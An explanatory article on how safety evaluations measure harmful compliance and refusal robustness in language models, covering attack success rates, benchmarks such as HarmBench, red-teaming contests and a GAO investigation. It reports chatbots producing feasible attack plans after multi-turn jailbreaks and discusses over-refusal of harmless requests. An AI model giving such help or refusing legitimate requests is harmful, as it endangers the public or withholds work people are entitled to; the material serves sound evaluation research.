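# Measuring harmful outputs and refusal robustness in language models

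## What a safety evaluation of a language model tests

Safety evaluations of harmful output and refusal test whether a language model will help with something harmful, such as fraud or building a weapon, when a user asks. A tester sends the model a batch of requests, a person or a program judges the responses, and the result is usually a percentage. Developers also run other safety tests, some to measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, and others to look for misconduct that no user asked for.

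### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The pick is normally random, weighted by these probabilities, so the same request can produce different responses, and a request that fails once may work when sent again.

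A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the settings that affect a response, along with the maximum length and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's words. Testers can remove the randomness by having the model always pick the most likely token. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) did this in *HarmBench*, a public collection of harmful test requests, to save computation. Removing the randomness makes a test easier to repeat, but it can hide a harmful response that appears only one time in twenty.

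Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, which leaves it with little tendency to refuse requests. They then train it further to refuse harmful ones. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and the training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer, which for a harmful request is a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company also trains its models to reason at length before they answer, which helps them follow its policies. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model.) Because models learn to refuse from examples, and no rule in the program guarantees a refusal, a model may comply with a harmful request that looks unlike those examples.

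So developers add other defences. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish defences that change the model itself from those outside it, mainly filters on its inputs and outputs. Many of these filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the exchange as it happens and block it if it looks harmful. On Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2026, a blocked cybersecurity request goes to a less capable model instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A later Anthropic post about the model lists two further layers: access controls, which limit who may use a product, and offline monitoring, which looks for misuse after the fact. "Safeguards" is the general term for everything a developer puts in place to stop harmful output, including refusal training.

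A company can sell the same model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. It makes little sense to ask whether "the model" is safe without specifying which of the two is meant.

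### Three meanings of "safe"

People use the word "safe" for three different properties. One is whether the model complies with plainly worded harmful requests, made without trickery. A response that gives real help with such a request is harmful compliance, even if it includes disclaimers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes such a test, with requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no system prompt, 94.67% of the responses were harmless.

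In some of the failures, the model declined the explicit request but then gave closely related practical detail. In one case, it would not name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer, much as a nurse at a needle exchange might. Anthropic deliberately grades such responses strictly to see a wider range of possible failures.

A safety evaluation may also test whether a model keeps refusing when someone tries to get around its refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. It may use an odd framing, disguise the request, or work towards it gradually over a long conversation. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, by hand or by machine, to find its faults. In an account of the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set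 of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may somewhat overstate Astra's improvement. For the fixed jailbreak tests in the system card, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to beat past GPT models, so the older models should be expected to score low. If OpenAI built the cybersecurity set the same way, part of the gap comes from the test's design.

A safety evaluation also tests whether the model still answers harmless requests. Refusing one, such as a pharmacist's question about overdoses, is called over-refusal. A refusal score means little on its own, because a program that refused every message would get a perfect score on plain harmful requests and would also resist every attacker. Anthropic therefore runs a matching set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The results for four of its models are below, both without a system prompt and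 on claude.ai, the company's consumer product, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, no system prompt | Harmless responses to harmful requests, claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, no system prompt | Refusals of harmless requests, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
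| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Among Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, tested without a system prompt, the models that refused harmless requests more often also did better on harmful ones. Fable 5 was an exception. It did best of the four on harmful requests and refused almost no harmless ones, so the trade-off is a tendency that better training can overcome.

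### From requests to a percentage

Most tests of harmful compliance follow the same steps. The tester assembles a set of harmful requests. The tester may then use an attack to rewrite them or wrap them in a longer conversation, a step that tests of plain compliance skip. The tester sends each request to the model, and a judge decides whether the response counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, a simple program that searches for stock phrases of apology, or another language model that applies written criteria. Finally, the tester adds up the verdicts. A benchmark, such as HarmBench, is a fixed set of requests with a fixed procedure for running and scoring them, so that other people can repeat the test on other models.

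Take an invented case. A tester writes 200 requests, each with a different harmful goal, and sends each of them to a chatbot once, with no attack. The judge marks 6 of the 200 responses as harmful. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful goals for which the judge says the attack succeeded:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(R_i, P_i) = \frac{6}{200} = 3\%$$

Here *N* is the number of goals, *P*ᵢ is a request, *R*ᵢ is the response to it, and *J* is 1 when the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. This example contains no attacks, but Chouldechova and colleagues treat an unaltered request as a special case of an attack that changes nothing, so the calculation is the same. Some developers report the share of harmless responses instead. Anthropic's measure, the harmless response rate, would be 97% for the invented chatbot.

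### The choices behind the 3%

An equally honest tester could have measured a different failure rate for the same chatbot by choosing different requests. Suppose all six failures came from 20 requests about illegal drugs. The failure rate is then 30% for drug requests and zero for everything else, and a tester who had included 40 drug requests among the 200 would probably have reported about 6% instead of 3%.

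Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which are about things with both legitimate and harmful uses. According to Anthropic, the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use queries (2%) and none of the harmful ones (0%), or 1% of queries overall.

The difficulty of the test cases matters as much as their subject. OpenAI builds its main tests of harmful requests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Likewise, the invented 3% does not estimate how often the chatbot's users get harmful help, because most of them never ask for it, and those who do may ask in ways the tester did not think of.

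The tester also sent each request only once. Because a model's responses to the same request vary, a second try at the 194 requests that failed might well add a few successes, and a persistent attacker would keep trying. When OpenAI tests its models against attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation, it limits the number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Results from both kinds of test may be reported as a success rate, but a test like OpenAI's measures how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, while the 3% measures how often a single attempt does.

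The judge flagged six responses, but the number that were harmful may differ. If it wrongly flagged two harmless responses and missed five harmful ones, the true count is nine and the true rate is 4.5%. Seemingly minor test settings can also affect the result. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which testers cut off the model's output could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge was a program that matched phrases. Earlier papers had not agreed on a length, so Mazeika and colleagues concluded that comparisons between those papers were close to meaningless.

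Which safeguards were running during the evaluation may matter most. In Anthropic's results, the claude.ai system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 on harmful requests without the system prompt, but worse with it. Both sets of results leave out other protections that Anthropic applies in its products. OpenAI also tests harmful requests with system-level safeguards off, because it wants the model's own behavior to meet its standard without their help. That is sensible to measure, but customers use the model with the safeguards on.

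Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the testers made different choices of this kind. A reader who sees a rate of 3% for one model and 5% for another cannot tell which model is safer without knowing what choices each tester made.

### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers run most safety evaluations themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house and paid outside firms to attack the safeguards. One firm, Trajectory Labs, attacked the cybersecurity safeguards for about 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Government bodies such as the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute also test models.

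Academics have mostly tried to make the results public and comparable. For *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 models, all since superseded, through the same five benchmarks. Few such results had been published before. They found no published results on any of the five for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. They also complained that outside testing was often opaque. The British institute, for example, had reported results for five models without naming them.

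The results help developers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with how much filtering. Anthropic, for example, considers outside testers' findings when making launch decisions. When the company released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

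Governments also act on such findings, as the US government did with Fable 5 three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic says the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, because every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but a jailbreak can defeat a safeguard without making anyone more dangerous.

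The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI had tested the old and the new safeguards. The 99% figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well the classifier would block new ones. When Anthropic brought the model back, it conceded that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

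## When to use open-ended red teaming and when to use a fixed test

In a fixed test, a tester writes a set of requests in advance, say 200, sends them all to a chatbot and counts the harmful responses. A red teamer usually starts with only a goal, such as getting help with a fraud, and tries whatever seems promising after each response. Red teaming is for finding out whether a failure exists, while a fixed test is for estimating how common it is and whether one model fails more than another.

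### What one jailbreak proves

A single jailbreak proves that a model can fail in a particular way. If a developer claims that its safeguards always stop requests for help with a nerve agent, one response that gives real help refutes the claim, however many other requests the model refused.

A single successful jailbreak shows that a model can fail, but little else. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many attempts failed first, and they can't use it to rank models unless testers tried equally hard to break each one. Trends are also hard to see from single successes. Suppose a jailbreak worked once in 10 attempts last year and works once in 10,000 now. Attackers now have a much harder time, but a persistent one can still get a screenshot that looks the same as last year's.

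A failed search is harder to interpret. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent of one another, then the chance of making *n* attempts and finding nothing is

$$P(\text{no success in } n \text{ attempts}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a weakness shows up on average once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of missing it, and one who makes 3,000 still has a 5% chance. So a developer's statement that its red team found nothing means little unless it also reports how hard the team looked, as Anthropic did when it reported Trajectory Labs' attack on Fable 5.1. Even when the effort is reported, these percentages understate the chance of a miss, because people tend to try variations on a few ideas, and thousands of variations on a bad idea can leave a different weakness untested.

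A tester can also measure how much effort an attack takes. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organization FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. All four might break for enough money, but a buyer or regulator still learns much more from the price than from the fact that someone has jailbroken the model.

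### The case for a fixed test

The main advantage of a fixed test is that the tester knows the denominator for any failure rate. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-olds. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, they ran 18 scenarios about school shootings, assassinations and bombings of places of worship, and collected 720 responses. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%.

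The testers gave every chatbot the same scenarios, so the differences between products probably have little to do with how persistent the testers were. Readers can also use the counts to check how much one product affects an average. The chatbots discouraged violence in 12% of responses on average, but Claude did so in 76%. If each chatbot contributed equally to the average, the other nine discouraged violence only about 5% of the time, and Claude accounts for most of the 12%.

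Engadget also quotes DeepSeek's chatbot, which ended some advice on choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Readers are likely to remember that line and forget the percentages, but it comes from one of 720 responses and can't show whether DeepSeek did better or worse than Perplexity. People who publish red-teaming results choose which ones to show, and they have a strong incentive to choose the most shocking. In a fixed test, they have to count every response, including the unremarkable ones.

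A fixed test can also include mundane harmful requests that red teamers may find too dull to try. Red teamers who choose their own targets are drawn to bombs and bioweapons. They have little incentive to check whether a chatbot will fake a landlord's reference in Portuguese, although small frauds are surely far more common than terrorism.

Finally, a tester can repeat a fixed test. When a developer changes its safeguards, running the same requests again gives some idea of whether the change helped. Other people can run them too, although Kaiyom and colleagues found when they assembled HELM Safety that developers had often run different tests.

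The 75% figure covers 18 scenarios about violence that apparent teenagers put to chatbots available in late 2025, so it is not a general measure of how dangerous chatbots are. It does give a rate for those conditions, which a collection of screenshots cannot.

### What a fixed test misses

A fixed test can include only the failures its designers thought of. It is often a list of single messages, while a person trying to get around a refusal can rephrase the request, change the subject and return to the request later, and build on any partial answers the model has given.

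In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues tested defences that had held automated single-message attacks to success rates below 10%. When human red teamers attacked the same defences over multi-turn conversations, they succeeded more than 70% of the time on requests from HarmBench. Li and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 each.

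That study gave its human attackers several turns and its automated attacks only one, so some of the humans' advantage may have come from the extra turns. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues got a different result in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025). They analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 challenges on Crucible, a platform for practicing attacks on AI systems. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But only 5.2% of the users automated anything, and they were probably among the more skilled, which would explain part of the gap.

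It remains unclear whether people or programs make better attackers, and the answer has probably changed now that developers train models specifically to attack other models. It is safer to conclude that a model's good score against single-message attacks is a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks in a conversation.

A fixed test can include conversations of several turns. For the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), researchers at McGill University in Canada held adversarial conversations of this kind with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. If testers write every message beforehand, the later ones may not make sense as replies to the model. Letting a person or a program improvise makes the conversations more realistic but somewhat less uniform, so the results are harder to compare.

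Fixed tests also become less useful over time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score too high for the tests to separate good models from better ones. The models may have become harder to attack in general, or their developers may have trained them on the test requests or similar ones, in which case they may do no better on new requests. Testers can't tell which happened from the score alone, which is one reason some keep their requests private.

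### Crowds and machines as red teamers

Armies and cybersecurity companies have long used red teams, people who play the enemy to find weak points before a real enemy does. Two large studies from 2022 brought red teaming to language models, and both tried to quantify the results.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers talked with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn the assistant offered two responses and the worker chose the more harmful one, which turned the conversation harmful faster than ordinary use would. At the end, the worker rated how successful the attack was. The study collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types.

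Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no clear trend. One of these other types wrote several candidate responses and used a second model to discard the more harmful ones. Models of this type were the hardest to attack at any size, but partly because they were evasive, so they might have done badly on a test of harmless requests.

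This open-ended red teaming still supported a comparison between types of model, because many workers attacked every type under the same instructions. However, about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results are less representative than the total suggests and depend heavily on what those 50 chose to try. The workers also judged their own success, and other people who reviewed a sample of the attacks often disagreed about which had succeeded.

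In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, used a language model instead of crowdworkers to write questions. A chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Of 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) got an offensive answer.

The researchers then trained the question-writing model further, rewarding it whenever it provoked an offensive answer. In one version, the rate of offensive answers rose above 40%. The chatbot had not changed, so the increase came from the questions. More than three quarters of them contained the word "invisible", because the question-writing model had found one line of questioning that worked and kept using it. The 3.7% run would have been more useful for learning how many different weaknesses the chatbot had.

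After 2022 the term "red teaming" spread quickly, and its meaning became vague. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed industry exercises and the research literature for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They found disagreement about what red teaming was for, which system the testers should attack, who should do it and with what resources, and what should happen to the findings. They accept that red teaming can be valuable, but argue that offering it as the answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that does little to protect anyone.

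"We red-teamed the model" may refer to a few employees trying prompts for an afternoon or to an effort as large as the 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models, so readers need to know which it means.

### Four covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators tried to get two of them to plan a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, all four produced feasible information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. Every platform at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques.

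The way they did so is a good argument for red teaming. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the investigation, the investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They started with prewritten prompts from a US standards agency, a nonprofit research organization and academic studies. These failed on all four platforms, so a fixed test made up of them would have found nothing wrong. The investigators then improvised, basing each follow-up on the platform's last answer, and succeeded on all four.

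GAO also checked its results more carefully than most red teamers do. It consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies. Investigators also visited some of the places the platforms had suggested and found mistakes in the plans. According to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, one plan put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still judged the plans viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out. It did not mean that the attacks would succeed, and nobody built a bomb to test them.

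The tests show that in spring 2026 a patient person could get dangerous help from each of these four products without any exotic method. That finding is important, and four conversations are enough to support it, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate. GAO ran each platform only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports, and a platform that provides dangerous help every time could have produced the same result as one that does so one time in five. The tests also don't support a ranking, because GAO did not reveal which platform gave which plan and did not test any platform on both scenarios.

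All four companies told GAO that their products have improved since the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). They may well be right, but outsiders cannot check by rerunning the test, because GAO withheld the prompts to prevent misuse. GAO itself would have trouble repeating the test exactly, because a new model would give different answers and the old follow-ups would no longer fit.

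GAO adds that the information was not new, but that the platforms put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. How much time a chatbot saves an attacker is probably the most important thing to know. Measuring it would require a comparison group, preferably of more than a handful of people, who attempted the same planning without a chatbot.

OpenAI responded to the investigation with a different count. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9%. GAO set out to get one attack plan from ChatGPT and got it, a failure rate of 100%. Both rates are correct. OpenAI's may help its engineers find the responses that need fixing, but GAO's is closer to what the public cares about, because an attacker can put up with hundreds of refusals before getting a plan. An attacker may also be able to assemble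 a plan from responses that look acceptable individually.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, said that a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" from an AI platform in less than 12 hours. The four tests support that, at least for the versions GAO used. Hassan also said that if Congress does not act, a major attack planned with AI is a question of "when — not if". That may be true, but it depends on how many people try, how many of them could carry out a plan, and how often the police stop them, none of which the tests measured.

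### Red teaming with a denominator

Gray Swan runs public contests, called the Arena, in which people compete for prize money by breaking the safeguards of AI models. The first opened in September 2024. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, recalls that contestants often broke Chinese open models within minutes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants could usually break them within about a day.

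The contests have since become large enough to yield statistics. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 per 100 messages. These figures appear under a contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026, but Gray Swan does not state which period they cover. Most likely they cover that contest alone. They cannot be totals for the whole Arena, which has hosted 8.5 million conversations since 2024, each with at least one message. If they cover only the contest, the average participant sent more than 100 messages a day, which suggests that some used scripts.

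Only 1,179 of the contest's participants, or 26%, broke anything, but together they succeeded more than 150,000 times. If a developer had hired a few of the other 3,329 as its red team, it could have truthfully reported that red teaming found no weaknesses.

The 2.8% is the number of breaks per message, not the share of harmful goals that someone achieved, so it is not an attack success rate in the usual sense. Most messages in a long conversation may be preparation, which would lower the figure. But anyone who finds a trick that works has reason to use it again, and that reuse would raise it. The successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, and they probably did not each find 133 different weaknesses.

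The figures are more useful for comparing models within a contest. In November, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. The same crowd attacked both over the same 12 days without knowing which model was which. Stronger participants might have concentrated on certain models, but that seems unlikely to explain a 38-fold difference.

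Comparing one contest with another is much riskier. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, argue that people generally should not compare red-teaming success rates across times, settings or systems. The Arena illustrates the problem with comparisons over time. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacks now demand more technical skill than they did in 2024, and that fewer people are willing and able to make them. If next year's break rate were half of this year's, the safeguards might have improved, or the best attackers might have stopped taking part.

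Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it tests. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for a contest this fall. These ties are a good reason for someone without them to run a similar contest, though they are not evidence that the numbers are wrong.

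### Using the two together

A sensible program uses red teaming to find new kinds of failure, then a fixed test to measure how common each kind is. Gray Swan, for example, collects attacks through contests and uses them in benchmarks that it runs on new models, with the test items kept private. Two of these benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The results for three models released in November 2026 are below.

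| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A contest would not have been a good way to produce this table, because the crowd would have had to attack every model equally hard. A fixed test alone would have needed someone to think of the attacks.

GAO's investigation could lead to a fixed test in the same way. A follow-up team might identify four methods that got around refusals in the original conversations, then write 50 harmful goals, ranging from grid attacks to arson. Trying every method on every goal ten times would take 2,000 conversations with each platform. The team could report how often each method got past each platform's refusals, and for which goals. It could also rerun the test after the companies updated their safeguards, to check whether the safeguards had improved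 as the companies said.

How to split a budget between red teaming and a fixed test depends on the harm. A developer may want to delay a release over a single jailbreak that reliably gets help with biological weapons, whatever the average failure rate, so it makes sense to spend heavily on skilled red teamers and give them plenty of time. For insults or bad medical advice, the developer already knows that its model sometimes fails, so it would learn very little from another example. A fixed test would at least give it a failure rate, which it could use to see whether the next version is better.

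A test built from past attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. Developers learn to block them, sometimes without fixing the underlying weakness, and scores improve while attackers move on to new attacks. Red teaming therefore has to continue after the fixed test is built. Gray Swan, for example, has held 19 red-teaming contests since September 2024, about one every six weeks.

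## Defining harm and choosing the test requests

Before writing requests for a fixed test of a chatbot's safety, a tester has to specify what counts as a failure, which requests matter, and what the person making them is able to do. Until those are specified, the test can't give a numerical answer to whether the chatbot is safe.

### Turning "safe" into a quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues organize these decisions into a "probabilistic threat model". In computer security, a threat model describes who is attacking, what they want, and what access, knowledge and budget they have. The probabilistic version has three parts. The success criteria, *s*, determine whether a given response to a given request counts as harmful. The goal distribution, 𝒟, assigns a probability to each harmful request of interest. The conditions, 𝒞, cover the rest of the attack, such as how many messages the attacker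 may send and whether the attacker knows how the safeguards work.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its customer service chatbot would help with fraud. It might count a response as harmful if it contains practical steps for getting money out of someone by deception. The goals could be the fraud requests that customers send in a year, each weighted by how common it is. The conditions could be a single message from a user with no special skills, with the usual filters on. The bank's question now has a definite answer:

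$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(L(P); P) = 1 \,\right]$$

Here *L*(*P*) is the chatbot's response to the request *P*, and α is the probability that a request drawn at random from 𝒟 gets a harmful response under the stated conditions. In statistics, α is called an estimand, the true value that a measurement is meant to estimate. The bank can't observe α directly, so it estimates it by computing an attack success rate, using a list of requests in place of 𝒟 and a judge in place of *s*. If the list is unlike the requests the bank cares about, the rate will be wrong no matter how long the list is.

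The invented chatbot that gave harmful answers to 30% of drug requests, and to nothing else, scored 3% because drugs made up a tenth of the tester's list. In general, if each category *c* has a share *w* of the requests and its own failure rate, then

$$\alpha = \sum_c w_c\,\alpha_c$$

If drugs make up only 1% of the harmful requests that real users send, the failure rate in real use is 0.3%. Both figures are correct, but they estimate different things.

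Developers can work out the real share of each kind of request from their logs, but outsiders mostly can't. Even a developer may not want to use these shares, because requests for help with nerve agents are so rare that they would barely affect the average. Testers can reasonably give severe harms extra weight, as long as they publish the weights. The framework doesn't determine how much weight severe harms deserve or guarantee sensible criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but useless for measuring harm.

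### What counts as harm

Many tests define harm as a breach of a written policy, usually a developer's own rules for users. This is convenient because anyone can look up the rules, and a developer can hardly object to its own standard. But policies differ between companies, and companies keep revising them. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked some test requests against OpenAI's rules on political activity, they had to use an old version because the company had changed its policy several times since. A company may also ban a use because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, rather than because the use hurts anyone.

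Some content, such as a false accusation against a living person, is harmful whatever the reader does with it. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful content in detail for the benchmark of the same name from MLCommons, a nonprofit with companies and academics on its board. Its standard allows a response to describe most crimes but not to enable, encourage or endorse them. Describing the sexual abuse of children, however, is itself a violation.

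Another approach is to ask how much a response would help a wrongdoer, compared with what that person could find without the model. Under the AILuminate standard's version of this idea, a model may give general information of the kind a search engine would return, unless the user shows malicious intent. It may not go beyond common knowledge, for example by combining available facts into a plan of action. By that rule, the attack plans that GAO's investigators got from four chatbots were violations, even though the information in them was not new. A tester who counted only facts that nobody could find online would have passed all four chatbots.

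HarmBench's criteria are less demanding. Mazeika and colleagues count the model's attempt to comply as a success for the attacker, so a model that writes a program to record someone's keystrokes has failed even if the program doesn't work. They want to measure the model's safeguards separately from its skill, which makes sense for comparing safeguards, since a more capable model with the same training would presumably write a working program. But a high attack success rate on HarmBench therefore doesn't show that a model is useful to criminals.

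Even careful standards contain choices that other testers would reject. In AILuminate, a response with medical, legal, financial or voting advice is acceptable if it includes a disclaimer, and judges must ignore whether the advice is true. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it measures caution more than harm, because a response that recommends a wrong dose passes if it has a disclaimer and one that recommends the correct dose fails if it doesn't.

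### Hate speech, politics and privacy

People broadly agree that a chatbot shouldn't help with fraud, but they disagree about hate speech and political content. The AILuminate standard bans responses that dehumanize people for sensitive personal characteristics but permits responses that dehumanize them for their profession, criminal history or political affiliation. Some testers would find that too lenient. Others would object to any rule against writing campaign material, which is ordinary paid work. Feffer and colleagues call such contested harms "dissentive risks" in their review of red teaming.

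Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much these disagreements affect results. They tested 13 open models on five benchmarks whose categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies. For each category, they measured the correlation between different benchmarks' rankings of the models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. For comparison, they also checked how closely the rankings in each category matched those in other categories of the same benchmark.

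| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The choice of benchmark made little difference for fraud. But a model's ranking for hate on one benchmark was a better guide to its rankings on other subjects in that benchmark than to its ranking for hate on other benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this analysis exploratory because they matched the categories by name, and requests under the same name may not test quite the same thing. Still, a claim that one model is "safer on hate speech" than another may depend on which benchmark was used.

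Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The refusal benchmarks often ranked the models in unrelated orders, and sometimes in opposite ones. Refusal may be several different abilities under one name, so they don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Some of the disagreement also comes from the format. A multiple-choice refusal test ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

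The amount of evidence a tester requires before calling a response harmful can matter even more than the category of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied each benchmark's scoring method to the same model responses to requests from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. ForbiddenQuestions' own method, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, flagged 97% of the responses. A method that requires specific harmful details flagged about 12%, and the other three flagged between 29% and 45%. The methods also used different judge models, one of them quite old, so the definitions of harm may not explain the whole gap.

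### Building the list

HarmBench, from 2024, is a useful example because Mazeika and colleagues explain most of their choices. To choose the subjects, they first had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of the researchers used the summary as a guide and wrote requests by hand that they thought would break laws or widely held norms. They produced 510 requests in seven subject categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm.

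They also sorted the requests into four types by form. The 200 standard requests are self-contained, like those in earlier collections. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 110 come with an image, such as a photograph of a lock that the user wants to pick. The remaining 100 are contextual, meaning that each refers to an accompanying text. In one, the model gets a profile of an invented voter and has to write her a personalized email with a false story about ballot fraud.

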